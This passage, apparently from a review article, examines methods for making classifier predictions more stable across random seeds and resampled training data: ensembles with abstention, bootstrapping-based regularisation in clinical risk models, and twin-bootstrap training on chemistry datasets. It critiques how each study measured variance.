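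*On Fairness and Stability*, a 2023 study by Khan, Herasymuk and Stoyanovich, also examined variance and fairness together. According to Cooper and colleagues, it covered more types of classifier on fewer datasets and didn't consider abstention. They also point out that Chen and colleagues built their theory on variance but didn't measure it directly in their experiments. An analyst who wants to know whether a fairness method is safe to use should therefore measure disagreement for each group before and after applying the method, and reapply it each time the model is retrained.

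### Making the predictions themselves more stable

An ensemble that abstains leaves some people without a prediction, so other researchers have tried to reduce the variation instead. They don't all reduce the same kind of variation, so their results are hard to compare.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* studies random seeds in medical imaging. For each combination of dataset and network design, the researchers trained 50 copies of a pretrained network that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which the copies weren't unanimous ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Ensembles with abstention reduced the disagreement. Because all 50 copies were trained on the same images, the experiment can't show how much predictions would change if the training images came from other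 patients.

A larger network made predictions more stable where it was also more accurate. On the breast ultrasounds, replacing a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 percentage points. But 30.8% of the images changed status, with about 22% gaining unanimous predictions and 9% losing them. On blood cells, abdominal scans and X-rays, where accuracy changed by less than a point, stability hardly changed either.

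*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* aims to make a single network as stable as an ensemble, since a single network is easier to explain to doctors. The analyst first trains 200 networks on bootstrap replicates, then trains the final network on the full dataset with an added penalty. The penalty is the average distance between the logarithms of the final network's predicted risks and those of the bootstrap networks. The table shows the average distance, on test cases, between a network's predicted risk and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks.

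| Dataset | Ordinary network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| GUSTO-I (heart attacks) | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill patients) | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The networks separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well. Bagging all 200 bootstrap networks gave even smaller distances.

The quantity in the table is a distance from a central prediction, like main-prediction variance under absolute loss. The penalty pulls the network towards the bootstrap networks, so we would expect it to be closer to their median. But two penalised networks trained on different patients might still disagree, because the median would also move. To test whether they agree, the researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure, including training the 200 bootstrap networks, on several samples.

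The GUSTO-I result also depends heavily on one ordinary network. The paper tests, at the 5% level, whether each prediction lies unusually far from the bootstrap median. If the ordinary network were typical of the bootstrap networks, about 5% of its predictions would fail the test. In the simulation 6% failed, but on GUSTO-I 87% did. Either that network came from an unusual training run or training on the full dataset shifts predictions systematically. Either way, the fall from 0.059 to 0.019 does not reliably indicate how much the penalty would help with another network.

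*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* measures pairwise disagreement between complete retrainings, which is closer to what a user would notice. It compares several methods on nine chemistry datasets. Bagging five networks reduced the share of changed labels by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Averaging five networks that differed only in their seeds had no consistent effect, nor did two other methods that keep the data fixed.

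The paper also introduces twin-bootstrap training. Two networks train at the same time, each on its own replicate, with a penalty whenever their predicted probabilities differ. The final prediction is the average of those probabilities. On the dataset of enzyme-blocking molecules, this cut the share of changed labels from 16.1% to 5.7%. The median further reduction across datasets was 45% compared with bagging two networks, which takes about the same computing time. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

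The strength of the penalty has to be chosen carefully. The researchers chose it on one dataset, as the largest value that kept accuracy within 2 points of an ordinary network's. The same value lowered a pretrained image classifier's accuracy by 26 points. When they applied the same rule to that classifier, they got a penalty 30 times weaker, which preserved accuracy and still reduced the changes.

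These percentages probably overstate how much bagging would stabilise predictions across new training datasets. Every network in a bagged group is trained on a new replicate of the same original dataset, so two bagged groups become more alike as they grow, even if a new dataset would change both completely. Averaging networks trained on five independent replicates shrinks the spread of the scores by 55%, to 1/√5 of its original size. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, the share of changed labels should fall by about as much, and the observed reductions of 40% to 54% are close to that. The seed-only ensembles did not benefit from averaging over replicates, because all five of their networks shared one.

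Suppose the variance of a score is 0.004 between datasets and 0.006 between replicates of one dataset. Bagging five networks reduces the variance between replicates to 0.0012 but leaves the variance between datasets unchanged. A test that redraws replicates from one dataset would show an 80% fall in variance, but the total variance across fresh datasets would fall by 48%, from 0.010 to 0.0052. The twin-bootstrap results have the same weakness, since each pair of networks is also trained on two replicates of the original data.

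A fairer test treats each replicate as a new dataset and has the method resample only from that replicate. Cooper and colleagues' two-stage ensemble works this way, so the fall in abstentions on COMPAS from 54% to 11% is better evidence that bagging stabilises predictions when the data change, although all the replicates still come from one original sample.
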